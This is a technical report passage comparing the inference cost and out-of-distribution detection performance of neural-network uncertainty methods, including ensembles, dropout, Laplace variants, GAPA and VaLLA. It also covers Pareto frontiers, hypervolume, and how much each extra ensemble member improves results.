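Pass counts greatly overstated the extra time. The five-member ensemble took 1.3 to 2.5 times as long as the plain network, and 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout took 8 to 12 times as long. Each dropout pass therefore added only about 0.034 ms, a fifth of the time for one run of the plain network. Either fixed overheads make up much of that run, or CIFAR-10's small images leave most of this large GPU idle and the extra passes use that spare capacity.

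Single-pass methods are not always faster than the ensemble. KNN took longer because of its search, and ODIN's backward pass added time and roughly doubled peak memory. For most methods, latency and throughput are close to reciprocals, so the two columns amount to one measurement. Choi and colleagues tested batch sizes of 1 and 64 but do not specify which size each figure comes from, so the latencies may not show how long a single image would take.

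### Sampling on small processors

Extra passes add much more time on a processor without spare capacity. In *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, Klein (2025) ran LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, on the ARM Cortex-A72, the processor in the Raspberry Pi 4. For a batch of 128 images, one network took 8.17 ms and a ten-member ensemble took 81.69 ms. The number of MACs also rose tenfold, so each member took about as long as a single network.

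Software can affect inference time more than the number of passes does. Klein also measured a variational LeNet-5 that drew 30 samples for each of 10 images, which took 1,196 ms. Tuning a plain LeNet-5 for the chip with a compiler cut its time from 6.89 ms to 0.754 ms without changing the arithmetic. Thirty tuned passes would take about 23 ms, roughly a fiftieth of the variational network's time. Most of the difference probably comes from the software, since the variational network ran in Pyro, a general-purpose library for probabilistic models, instead of as compiled code. A simpler fully connected network showed a similar overhead, taking 735 ms to sample predictions for 10 images and 775 ms for 100.

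This affects Klein's main comparison, with the probabilistic forward pass. That method carries a mean and a variance through every layer, so it needs no sampling. It took 10.0 ms on the same 10 images, 119 times faster than the sampled network. It would be only about 2.3 times faster than 30 tuned plain passes, or somewhat more if the time to draw random weights were included.

Batch size also changed the speed gap between the methods on this chip. The probabilistic forward pass took 2.4 times as long as an ensemble whose members share all but the final layer when the batch was one image, and 19 times as long when it was 128. Klein attributes the widening gap to the work of moving pairs of means and variances through memory, while the shared ensemble consists mostly of matrix multiplications, which run efficiently in large batches.

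### Hardware that supplies the randomness

A digital processor has to generate random numbers for every sample. Klein and collaborators built a photonic prototype that takes them from light instead. The chip stores each weight as the transparency of a small cell, so passing light through the cell multiplies its intensity by the weight, and combining beams adds the results. The light source fluctuates randomly, so repeated measurements of the same computation give different samples. Different wavelengths fluctuate almost independently, so they can carry several samples through the chip at once.

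A Bayesian network needs to set the variance of each random value separately from its mean, but in a light pulse the two are linked. A pulse averaging n photons has a variance of n + n²/M, where M was about 10.6 in the prototype. One pulse averaging 100 photons has a variance of about 1,040. Ten independent pulses averaging 10 photons each have the same total mean but a total variance of about 194. The prototype therefore controls the noise by using either a few strong pulses or many weak ones.

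The cells change transparency too slowly to redraw the weights for each sample, so the network keeps its weights fixed and makes some activations random. Light intensity cannot be negative, which rules out negative weights on the chip, and the prototype has room for only a few weights. In a modified LeNet-5, Klein's team used the prototype for the pooling layers, which average neighbouring values. They trained the network on the digits 0 to 8 and tested it with 9 as the OOD class, and mutual information clearly separated the 9s from the other digits. Larger chips would have to preserve this separation while limiting the overhead of converting signals between light and electronics.

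### Costs before and outside the forward pass

Test-time figures leave out preparation, such as an ensemble's extra training runs or the fitting of a post-hoc method. Antorán and colleagues' tuning rounds for sampled Laplace on ImageNet took about 156 hours of TPU time in total. Spread over a million inputs, that is 0.56 seconds each, far more than a forward pass, but over a billion inputs it is 0.56 milliseconds each. Dehghani and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon that inference makes up 80–90% of machine-learning work, but preparation matters more for systems that need frequent retraining.

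Memory measurements can also omit stored data. KNN compares each input with features from the training set. Storing 512 features for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 102 MB at 32 bits per number. Yet Choi and colleagues' table lists the same peak memory for KNN as for the plain network. They measured only GPU memory, so the features were probably in main memory.

The right measure depends on what limits the system. A robot that must react to each camera frame needs low latency at batch size 1 on its own processor, and its slowest responses matter more than the average. A battery-powered sensor needs low energy use and a peak memory that fits the device. Multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) are the most practical measure for comparing papers that used different hardware, if the methods run ordinary forward passes and the papers count operations the same way.

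Xia and Bouganis's figures show that this choice can change which method is faster. If a system has one CPU and must respond within 70 ms, the Packed Ensemble meets the deadline but the deep ensemble does not. On one GPU, the deep ensemble checks a stored archive of a million images in 38 minutes, while the Packed Ensemble takes 50.

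## How is a Pareto frontier drawn and read?

With one measure of cost and one of detection, each method becomes a point on a plot. Method A dominates method B if A costs no more, detects at least as well, and does better on at least one of the two. With cost c and AUROC d, the conditions are:

c(A) ≤ c(B) and d(A) ≥ d(B), with at least one of them strict

The Pareto frontier consists of the methods that no other method in the comparison dominates. Among these methods, a higher AUROC always comes with a higher inference cost.

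A short procedure finds it:

1. Sort the methods from cheapest to most expensive. If two cost the same, put the one with the higher AUROC first.
2. Keep the cheapest method and note its AUROC as the best so far.
3. Walk up the list. Keep a method if its AUROC beats the best so far, and update the best. Otherwise discard it.

This works because any method that dominates another has an equal or lower inference cost, so it comes earlier in the list. The one exception is a pair of methods that tie on both measures. Neither dominates the other, so both should stay.

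### CIFAR-10 against SVHN

In a February 2026 comparison, Bergna and colleagues attached uncertainty methods to pretrained ResNets with 20, 32, 44 and 56 layers. They used CIFAR-10 as the ID data and SVHN as the OOD data. Even the largest of these networks, ResNet-56, has only about 0.85 million weights, a thirtieth as many as ResNet-50.

The table lists their results for the two deeper networks, sorted by time on ResNet-44. GAPA, the paper's own method, adds uncertainty to the network's activations. SNGP replaces the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The subset Gaussian process treats a linearised network as a Gaussian process and uses only part of the training data.

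| Method | ResNet-44 time (s) | AUROC | On frontier | ResNet-56 time (s) | AUROC | On frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.761 | 0.885 | yes | 0.949 | 0.924 | yes |
| Laplace, diagonal | 0.947 | 0.860 | | 1.12 | 0.923 | |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.962 | 0.895 | yes | 1.16 | 0.934 | yes |
| Variational network | 1.03 | 0.890 | | 1.18 | 0.929 | |
| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | 1.97 | 0.894 | | 2.18 | 0.933 | |
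| GAPA | 2.85 | 0.931 | yes | 3.30 | 0.953 | yes |
| SNGP | 2.89 | 0.901 | | 3.01 | 0.940 | yes |
| Laplace, KFAC | 3.62 | 0.855 | | 4.13 | 0.917 | |
| ELLA | 78.3 | 0.885 | | 91.0 | 0.924 | |
| VaLLA | 272.9 | 0.928 | | 363.8 | 0.960 | yes |
| Gaussian process (subset) | 357 | 0.897 | | 382 | 0.936 | |
| Sampled Laplace | 2,510 | 0.899 | | 2,840 | 0.944 | |

On ResNet-44, the plain network is first on the list, with an AUROC of 0.885. Diagonal Laplace scores lower, and last-layer Laplace raises the best AUROC to 0.895. The variational network and last-layer Laplace with KFAC both score slightly below that. GAPA then raises the best to 0.931, and no later method exceeds it. VaLLA reaches 0.928, but GAPA dominates it because it achieves a higher AUROC in about 1% of the time.

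The ResNet-56 frontier has five methods, because SNGP was faster than GAPA there and VaLLA had the highest AUROC. The last step, from GAPA to VaLLA, adds 0.007 to the AUROC but takes 110 times as long. VaLLA puts seven more pairs in every thousand in the right order, which reduces the share in the wrong order from 4.7% to 4.0%. The first step, from the plain network to last-layer Laplace, adds 0.010 to the AUROC for only 22% more time.

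Deng and colleagues timed predictions for the whole CIFAR-10 test set of 10,000 images. If Bergna and colleagues did the same, their ResNet-56 times work out to 0.33 ms per image for GAPA and 36 ms for VaLLA. A million images would then take 5.5 minutes with GAPA and 10 hours with VaLLA. VaLLA would process only 27 images per second, too few to keep up with a camera that records 30.

More computation often did not improve out-of-distribution detection in this comparison. ELLA took 103 times as long as the plain ResNet-44 but had the same AUROC. Sampled Laplace was the slowest method on both networks, and GAPA dominated it on both.

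### A different score, a different frontier

An uncertainty method can produce several scores, and its position on the plot depends on which one the researcher uses. Bergna and colleagues report two scores for small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), with the other dataset as OOD data. The times below are for networks trained on MNIST. The Fashion-MNIST times are within 8% of these, except for the subset Gaussian process, which took 2,270 s on Fashion-MNIST and 23,500 s on MNIST.

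| Method | Time (s) | MNIST, predictive entropy | MNIST, mutual information | Fashion-MNIST, predictive entropy | Fashion-MNIST, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.24 | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.846 | 0.821 |
| GAPA, diagonal | 2.05 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.941 | 0.993 |
| Laplace, diagonal | 2.39 | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 2.85 | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.909 | 0.970 |
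| Linear probing | 3.6 | 0.884 | 0.883 | 0.785 | 0.776 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 4.3 | 0.923 | 0.944 | 0.850 | 0.911 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 4.6 | 0.924 | 0.924 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| DDU (feature density) | 8.2 | 0.921 | 0.919 | 0.876 | 0.983 |
| GAPA, full | 8.92 | 0.969 | 0.983 | 0.990 | 0.997 |
| Deep ensemble | 11.9 | 0.936 | 0.962 | 0.863 | 0.938 |
| VaLLA, 100 inducing points | 16.4 | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.925 | 0.963 |
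| Last-layer Laplace, KFAC | 17.6 | 0.923 | 0.928 | 0.849 | 0.717 |
| VaLLA, 200 inducing points | 18.3 | 0.919 | 0.934 | 0.937 | 0.970 |
| ELLA | 148.7 | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.846 | 0.765 |
| Gaussian process (subset) | 23,500 | 0.934 | 0.904 | 0.867 | 0.962 |

With MNIST as ID data and predictive entropy as the score, the frontier consists of the plain network, diagonal GAPA and KFAC Laplace. With mutual information, diagonal GAPA dominates KFAC Laplace because it is faster and has a higher AUROC (0.976 against 0.971). KFAC Laplace dominates full GAPA when the score is predictive entropy, but full GAPA has the highest AUROC with mutual information and so joins the frontier. With Fashion-MNIST as ID data, the frontier consists of the plain network and the two versions of GAPA under both scores.

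The table gives the plain network AUROCs of 0.919 and 0.821 under mutual information, but a single prediction always has zero mutual information, so these should be 0.5. They must come from some other score. The plain network is still on the frontier, because the fastest method belongs there whatever its AUROC.

The CIFAR-10 tables give one AUROC per method, apparently computed from predictive entropy, which is the paper's main score according to its appendix. Readers therefore cannot redraw the CIFAR-10 frontiers with mutual information.

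### Methods that are missing

A frontier describes only the methods in the comparison. Adding a method can remove others from the frontier, but a dominated method stays off it, because the method that dominates it is still in the comparison.

The CIFAR-10 tables omit deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, although the MNIST table includes both. Bergna and colleagues describe these methods as effective but often incompatible with deployments that allow only a single pass. That may explain the omission, but the CIFAR-10 tables do include VaLLA, which takes 359 times as long as the plain network on ResNet-44.

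An ensemble could well have changed the frontier. Two ResNet-44 members run one after the other would take about 1.5 s, so they would join the frontier with any AUROC above 0.895. With an AUROC of 0.931 or more, they would also remove GAPA from it. Five members would take about 3.8 s and would need an AUROC above 0.931 to join. In the MNIST table, diagonal GAPA dominates both the ensemble and dropout, but that result comes from much simpler networks and data.

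FMGP, from *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024), is also absent. Like VaLLA, it leaves the network's predictions unchanged and learns only their variance. It uses a freely chosen kernel instead of one built from the Jacobian, which avoids the derivatives that make VaLLA slow at test time. Its experiments ran on an Nvidia A100, so its times may not be comparable with Bergna and colleagues'.

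### Where the times come from

The time for each of the two shallower networks equals the ResNet-44 time multiplied by the ratio of depths, 20/44 or 32/44, to within rounding.

| Method | ResNet-20 AUROC | Reported time (s) | ResNet-44 time × 20/44 | ResNet-32 AUROC | Reported time (s) | ResNet-44 time × 32/44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.876 | none | 0.346 | 0.909 | none | 0.553 |
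| Laplace, diagonal | 0.866 | 0.43 | 0.430 | 0.882 | 0.69 | 0.689 |
| Variational network | 0.865 | 0.47 | 0.468 | 0.885 | 0.75 | 0.749 |
| GAPA | 0.907 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.926 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| SNGP | 0.875 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 0.890 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| Laplace, KFAC | 0.877 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.903 | 2.63 | 2.63 |
| VaLLA | 0.940 | 124 | 124 | 0.933 | 199 | 198 |
| Gaussian process (subset) | 0.870 | 162 | 162 | 0.885 | 260 | 260 |
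| Sampled Laplace | 0.885 | 1,140 | 1,141 | 0.905 | 1,830 | 1,825 |

The fitting times follow the same ratios more closely than separate measurements normally would. From ResNet-44 to ResNet-56, depth grows by a factor of 1.27, while time grows by factors ranging from 1.04 for SNGP to 1.33 for VaLLA. The match suggests that the shallower networks' times are scaled estimates. The discussion of these tables does not explain it, and the match alone does not show how the times were obtained.

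Multiplying all the inference times by the same factor doesn't change the order of the methods, so the two shallower networks add evidence about AUROC but little about inference time. If the plain network is the fastest, the frontier for both shallower networks consists of the plain network, GAPA and VaLLA. On ResNet-20, VaLLA's AUROC is 0.033 higher than GAPA's and it takes 95 times as long, which is a considerably larger gain for the extra time than on ResNet-56.

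Software also affects measured inference time. Daxberger and colleagues found that last-layer Laplace with KFAC predicts in essentially the same time as the plain network, and that sampling the logits instead of using the probit formula adds about 20%. In Bergna and colleagues' tables, the same method took 2.6 times as long as the plain network on ResNet-44 and 14 times as long on MNIST. If it ran at close to the plain network's speed, its AUROC of 0.894 would put it on the ResNet-44 frontier. Neither the CIFAR-10 section nor the full-results appendix gives the processor or batch size, so a reader cannot tell what causes the difference.

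Some MNIST and Fashion-MNIST values also differ between the paper's main table and the appendix table that adds standard deviations. On Fashion-MNIST, the ensemble has an AUROC by mutual information of 0.938 and an accuracy of 0.859 in the main table, but 0.983 and 0.839 in the appendix. GAPA's Fashion-MNIST AUROC by predictive entropy is 0.941 for the diagonal version and 0.990 for the full version in the main table, but 0.973 in the appendix. The captions do not explain the differences. On MNIST, replacing diagonal GAPA's values with the appendix's 0.960 and 0.972 would not change either frontier.

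### Axes and error bars

Frontier plots usually have a logarithmic cost axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios. On a linear axis reaching Sampled Laplace's 2,840 s, the eight fastest methods on ResNet-56 would all fall within the first 0.15% of the width. The logarithmic axis separates them, but it also makes VaLLA's extra six minutes look small. Stretching an axis never changes which methods are on the frontier, because dominance depends only on how the methods rank on each axis.

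Some plots join the frontier's points with sloping lines. A staircase is more accurate, because sloping lines pass through combinations of inference time and AUROC that no tested method achieved. With a limit of 100 s on ResNet-56, the best available AUROC is still GAPA's 0.953.

Small differences in time can decide which methods are on the frontier. On ResNet-44, SNGP is off the frontier because it took 0.04 s longer than GAPA, but the appendix reports a standard deviation of 0.14 s for each of those times. A repeat of the experiment could easily put SNGP on the frontier.

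For AUROC, Bergna and colleagues report standard deviations below 0.001 over five seeds, and VaLLA's 0.007 advantage is a clear gain compared with that spread. But the backbones were pretrained, so the seeds probably miss most of the variation from retraining the network. *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (2024) reports larger spreads for the same pair of datasets on a bigger network, Wide ResNet-28-10: 0.946 ± 0.005 for the plain network, 0.960 ± 0.004 for SNGP and 0.965 ± 0.010 for last-layer Laplace. The plain network's spread must come from retraining, because a fixed network always gives an image the same score. Differences of that size could cancel or reverse VaLLA's advantage. An engineer with one finished network can rely on the smaller spread, but someone choosing a method for future networks should treat 0.007 as close to a tie.

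### Methods with a dial

Many methods have a setting, such as the number of dropout passes or ensemble members, that trades more inference compute for better detection. Varying this setting produces a curve, and plotting only one point may show the method at a setting where it compares poorly.

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) plots such curves for a different task, labelling the pixels of an image. With Monte Carlo dropout, the AUROC of the uncertainty score was 0.811 after 5 passes (0.24 s) and 0.836 after 10 (0.47 s), then stayed between 0.832 and 0.838 up to 30 passes (1.42 s). Test-time augmentation, which runs one network on altered copies of the image, reached 0.881 in 0.86 s. This dominates dropout with 20 or 30 passes, as well as the five-member ensemble, which scored 0.833 in 3.90 s. If the comparison had included dropout only at 30 passes, dropout would have been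 missing from the frontier, although its 5-pass and 10-pass settings belong there.

GAPA has two settings, the number of training activations it stores and the number of nearest ones it uses for each input. On MNIST, storing 40,000 activations gave an AUROC of 0.953 in 16.9 s. Storing 55,000 gave the same AUROC in 20.4 s, so storing 40,000 dominates storing 55,000.

The number of neighbours affects GAPA's place on the MNIST frontier. Going from 1 neighbour to 500 raised the AUROC from 0.950 to 0.963 and multiplied the time by nearly eight, from about 2.1 ms to 16 ms. The main table lists diagonal GAPA at 0.963 and 2.05 s, but the configurations may differ, so the results need not conflict. If reaching 0.963 did take eight times as long, KFAC Laplace would dominate that setting when detection is scored by predictive entropy, and GAPA would stay on the frontier only with fewer neighbours.

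### Hypervolume

Researchers sometimes summarize a whole frontier with one number, for instance to compare two families of methods. The usual choice is hypervolume, which *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) defines as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a chosen reference point. With two axes, this region is an area made up of rectangles. Each method contributes a rectangle with the method at one corner and the reference point at the opposite corner, and overlaps count once (*Faster Computation of Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, 2014).

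Hypervolume never falls when a new method is added or when an existing one improves on one objective without getting worse on the other. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) notes that the true frontier therefore has the largest possible hypervolume, provided every point on it dominates the reference point.

The choice of reference point can reverse a comparison. For example, GAPA and VaLLA on ResNet-56 can be treated as two sets of one method each, with a reference AUROC of 0.5. If the reference time is 1,000 s, GAPA's area is (1,000 − 3.30) × 0.453, or about 452, and VaLLA's is 293. If the reference time is 100,000 s, GAPA's area is 45,299 and VaLLA's is 45,833. VaLLA takes six minutes longer, but that is a small fraction of 100,000 s, so its slightly higher AUROC gives it the larger area. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based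 Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) constructs a similar reversal between two larger sets. Measuring time on a logarithmic axis also changes the areas, and GAPA's would then be larger for any realistic reference time.

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2026) follows a common rule that puts the reference point beyond the frontier's worst value on each axis by a tenth of the frontier's range. On ResNet-56, this puts the reference point at about 400 s and an AUROC of 0.920. Removing GAPA from the frontier would shrink the total area by 35%, removing VaLLA by 2% and removing SNGP by about 0.01%. With a reference time of 4,000 s, removing VaLLA would shrink the area by 16%. A paper that reports hypervolume should therefore state its reference point and whether the axes are logarithmic.

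Dividing detection performance by inference cost gives a worse summary than a Pareto frontier. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* includes a column of AUROC per second, in which 5-pass dropout scores 3.38. Test-time augmentation scores about 1.0 when the ratio is calculated from its figures. A random score with an AUROC of 0.5 that took 0.01 s would score 50, higher than both.

### Costs off the plot

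A plot with two axes shows only one measure of computing time, and a method can be fast on that measure because it is slow on another. Last-layer Laplace is on the ResNet-56 frontier with an AUROC of 0.934 in 1.16 s, but it took 5,550 s to fit. The KFAC version took 62 s to fit and scored 0.933 in 2.18 s. If the test times cover 10,000 images, last-layer Laplace takes less total time than the KFAC version only after about 54 million images. VaLLA took 26,300 s (more than seven hours) to fit, compared with 10 s for GAPA.

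If fitting time were added as a third axis, the variational network and last-layer Laplace with KFAC would join the five methods already on the ResNet-56 frontier. Apart from exact ties, an extra axis can only add methods to the frontier, because a method must match or beat another on one more measure to dominate it. With enough axes, almost every method is on the frontier, so the comparison rules out few of them.

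GAPA's memory use is easy to overlook, but Bergna and colleagues name the storage of activations as its primary limitation. For a layer with 200 units, 55,000 stored activations take 44 MB at 32 bits per number. An MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of that width takes only about 0.8 MB.

### Choosing from the frontier

A ranking by AUROC alone ignores computation time. On ResNet-56, Sampled Laplace ranks third of twelve by AUROC, but it is not on the Pareto frontier because GAPA scores higher in about a thousandth of the time. The plain network ties for ninth but is on the frontier because nothing else is as fast. Drawing the frontier doesn't require deciding how much extra time a given gain in AUROC would justify.

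A Pareto frontier has no single best method, because the best choice depends on the time available for inference. On ResNet-56, the best choice is SNGP with 3.1 s for the test set, GAPA with 5 s, and VaLLA with ten minutes.

If each extra second must raise AUROC by a fixed minimum amount, and total time has no hard limit, SNGP is never the best choice. Moving from last-layer Laplace to SNGP gains 0.0032 of AUROC per extra second, and moving from SNGP to GAPA gains 0.045 per extra second. Whenever the first move is worthwhile, the second is too, so GAPA is the better choice.

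AUROC is only a proxy for the harm that errors cause. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) describes choosing the detector that minimises c₁ × FPR + c₂ × (1 − TPR), where FPR is the share of ID inputs the detector flags and TPR is the share of OOD inputs it flags. The weights c₁ and c₂ represent the harm from a false alarm and from a miss, and an engineer can add a term for computation.

Suppose 1% of a million inputs are OOD, and VaLLA detects one more in every hundred of these than GAPA does, with the same number of false alarms. VaLLA then misses 100 fewer OOD inputs but needs ten more hours of computing, which cost $20 on a processor that rents for $2 an hour. If each miss costs $1, VaLLA saves $100 and is worth the extra $20. If each miss costs 10 cents, it saves only $10, and GAPA is the better choice.

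## What does each extra ensemble member buy?

Each extra member of a deep ensemble costs another forward pass per input, but the benefit grows much more slowly than the cost.

Ensemble members make similar predictions near the training data because the labels constrain them all there. Further away, no labels constrain them, so they extrapolate differently depending on their random initial weights and data orders. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, fitted small networks to four points from a noisy sine curve, and the networks disagreed in the gaps between the points.

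### Why the gain shrinks

Averaging cancels the errors that vary from member to member and leaves the errors they share. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, worked out how fast this happens for negative log-likelihood. Suppose that, across random training runs, the probability a network gives to the correct class of an image has mean μ and variance σ². The expected loss of an ensemble of n networks is then approximately

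NLL(n) ≈ −log μ + σ² / (2μ²n)

The first term is the loss of an infinitely large ensemble. The second shrinks as 1/n, so two members give half of the possible gain, five give 80% and ten give 90%. With μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2, the loss is about 0.566 for one network, 0.522 for five and 0.516 for ten, and it cannot fall below 0.511 however many members are added.

Real networks also differ in how overconfident they are, which can distort the comparison. Lobacheva and colleagues therefore measured a calibrated loss, dividing the logits by a single number, the temperature, chosen to maximize the likelihood. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the calibrated loss of an ensemble with n members closely followed a power law, c + b·nᵃ. Here c is the loss of an infinite ensemble, b is the total possible gain, and a sets how quickly the loss approaches c. The theory predicts a = −1 for large ensembles. At a fixed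 temperature, the measured values were slightly above −1, so the loss fell a little more slowly than predicted.

*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) reports the same loss for ensembles of up to 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet. The last column shows the average improvement per member added since the row above.

| Members | MACs per image | Error | Calibrated loss | Improvement per added member |
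|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.09 billion | 23.8% | 0.935 | |
| 5 | 20.5 billion | 21.2% | 0.823 | 0.028 |
| 10 | 40.9 billion | 20.9% | 0.805 | 0.0036 |
| 50 | 204.5 billion | 20.6% | 0.788 | 0.0004 |

A power law through the first three losses has a ≈ −0.8, b ≈ 0.155 and c ≈ 0.780. It predicts 0.787 for 50 members, almost exactly the measured value. The common choice of five members fits this pattern. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a significant improvement with five members and little further improvement beyond ten.

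These losses measure predictions on ID images, but AUROC should level off for a similar reason. Suppose each member's uncertainty score is the sum of a part that depends on the input and random noise from its own training run. Both parts are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and OOD inputs score 2 higher on average. If the ensemble averages its members' scores, the AUROC is 0.841 with one member, 0.876 with two, 0.902 with five and 0.911 with ten. It can never exceed 0.921, because averaging removes only the training noise, and the part that depends on the input is higher for some ID inputs than for some OOD inputs.

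### How many networks is a method worth?

Ashukha and colleagues used the ensemble curve as a yardstick for other methods. The deep ensemble equivalent of a method that averages k predictions is the smallest deep ensemble that does at least as well:

DEE(k) = the smallest l ≥ 1 for which CLL_ensemble(l) ≥ CLL_method(k)

CLL is the calibrated log-likelihood, the negative of the loss above. Straight lines between the measured ensemble sizes allow fractional answers.

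Snapshot ensembles save the weights at several points in one long training run and average the predictions of the saved networks. On ImageNet, 50 snapshots had a loss of 0.830, slightly worse than the 0.823 of five independent networks. Their deep ensemble equivalent, the number of independent networks that would perform equally well, was 4.2, so they needed about 12 times as many forward passes as an equally good deep ensemble. With 50 samples, the equivalent was only 1.2 for a variational network and 1.0 for KFAC Laplace, the same as for the plain network.

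The results on smaller images varied more. With 100 samples on CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout was equivalent to 1.1 independent networks for one architecture and 1.4 for another. But 100 snapshots of a Wide ResNet matched 100 independent networks, perhaps because the independent networks had not trained for long enough. On the CIFAR datasets, snapshots and similar methods typically needed between a fifth and a half of the training that an equally good deep ensemble needed.

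With test-time augmentation, one ResNet-50 run on 50 randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image had a loss of 0.805, the same as an ensemble of ten independent networks. It used five times as many forward passes as the ensemble but stored only one set of weights.

Ashukha and colleagues deliberately left out OOD data, so a method that matches an ensemble of 1.2 networks by this measure could still match a larger ensemble at OOD detection.

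### Bayesian members

A deep ensemble samples a few separate solutions but ignores the other plausible weights around each one. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, tested whether adding those weights helps. Their tasks covered images, film-review sentiment and molecular properties. They trained 30 networks for each task and fitted an approximate posterior around each network. They then formed random ensembles of 2, 5, 10 and 20 members from this pool, with and without the posteriors.

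The posteriors included last-layer Laplace and SWAG, which continues training at a constant learning rate, records the weights after each epoch and fits a Gaussian to them. At test time, the Bayesian ensembles divided 200 posterior samples equally among their members. The table shows negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-100 test images for a Wide ResNet, without temperature adjustment.

| Members | Plain | With last-layer Laplace | With SWAG |
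|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.022 | 0.997 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 0.885 | 0.884 | 0.863 |
| 5 | 0.799 | 0.813 | 0.802 |
| 10 | 0.770 | 0.792 | 0.782 |
| 20 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.772 |
| Full passes with 20 members | 20 | 20, plus 200 draws of the last layer | 200 |

Bayesian members helped small ensembles and harmed large ones, probably because Bayesian inference and averaging both correct for overconfidence, and the two corrections add up. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.066 for one plain network and 0.020 for one SWAG network. With 20 members, it was 0.049 for the plain ensemble and 0.079 for the SWAG ensemble, because averaging had made the SWAG predictions underconfident. Shrinking the posteriors improved the likelihood in nearly every case that Jordahn and colleagues tried, which supports this explanation. Performance had levelled off by 200 posterior samples, so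 drawing more would not have helped.

The OOD detection tests on images used SVHN and whichever CIFAR dataset the network had not trained on. Bayesian ensembles had higher AUROCs at every ensemble size, but Jordahn and colleagues describe the advantage as very small for ten or more members. The best type of posterior varied with the dataset and network.

SWAG's small gain is hard to justify given the number of passes it needs. A SWAG ensemble needs 200 full passes whether it has one member or 20, because every sample changes all the weights. A plain two-member ensemble had a lower CIFAR-100 loss than a single SWAG network (0.885 against 0.960) with a hundredth of the passes. SWAG also needs far more memory, because it stores up to 100 weight-sized vectors per member for its Gaussian. Last-layer Laplace adds little computation to the plain ensemble, so it is a more plausible candidate for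 a Pareto frontier than SWAG.

### One larger network for the same computation

An engineer with enough compute for two passes of one network could instead run a single network that needs twice the computation. Lobacheva and colleagues found that, for the same total number of parameters, several medium-sized networks could have a lower calibrated loss than one large network. That result concerns in-distribution predictions and memory.

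Xia and Bouganis compared two-network ensembles with larger single networks by MACs, on tasks that included OOD detection. They trained EfficientNet (B0 to B4) and MobileNet-V2 classifiers on ImageNet at five sizes each, enlarging MobileNet-V2 by widening its layers and using higher-resolution images. They then paired two networks of each size. In selective classification, the pairs were slightly worse than larger single networks at low computation and could beat them at high computation. This makes sense if small networks still have a lot to gain from extra capacity.

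The OOD detection tests used Openimage-O, which covers many kinds of objects, and iNaturalist, which shows plants. They measured the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the system accepts 95% of ID images (FPR@95) or 80% (FPR@80). Enlarging a network usually lowered these rates, though larger EfficientNets did not always detect the plants better. Adding a second network of the same size reliably lowered them. When the system had to reject both OOD images and misclassified ID images, EfficientNet pairs beat larger single EfficientNets at every level of computation tested.

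Every pair used the same two random seeds, so the results do not show how much the findings would vary with other seeds. Xia and Bouganis cite earlier work in which larger ResNets improved OOD detection more consistently, but other researchers later found many ID images in that work's OOD test sets.

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, challenge the usual explanation for why ensembles help. They measured a network's uncertainty as U = 1 − Σp², which is zero when one class has all the probability. An ensemble's uncertainty then splits exactly into two parts:

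U(averaged prediction) = variance between members + average U of the members

If the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), the total uncertainty is 0.5, of which 0.32 is disagreement and 0.18 is the members' own uncertainty. If disagreement provides extra information about OOD inputs, it should be higher on OOD images than on ID images even when the members' own uncertainty is the same.

Abe and colleagues tested this with thirteen five-member ensembles, ten trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. Members disagreed more on OOD images overall. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement on ID and OOD data differed by at most a few percentage points. In a second test, they compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network of similar accuracy. The ensemble and the wider network tended to improve most over a single ResNet-18 on the same images.

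Their OOD images, however, were new or distorted examples of the same classes, which this report calls distribution shift. The results therefore do not show that disagreement is redundant on new classes, such as house numbers or unfamiliar plants. The second test also compared the two options at equal accuracy, so it does not show which is better at equal MACs.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. Xia and Bouganis detected OOD inputs by averaging the members' energy scores, which includes no disagreement term. Their ensembles must therefore have improved detection in some other way, probably by averaging out noise in the individual scores, as in the Gaussian example above. So ensembling can improve OOD detection even if disagreement adds little. A larger single network is a reasonable substitute for an ensemble under ordinary distribution shift, but the ImageNet results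 support adding a second member to detect new classes once the first is reasonably large.

### Large pretrained models

Most of these experiments used only members trained from scratch. Engineers now more often fine-tune a large pretrained network, which weakens ensembles. Members that start from the same pretrained weights tend to end up in the same low-loss region, so they make similar errors. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that combining fine-tuned networks helps much less than combining networks trained from scratch. Each extra pass through a large model also takes more compute than a pass through a smaller one.

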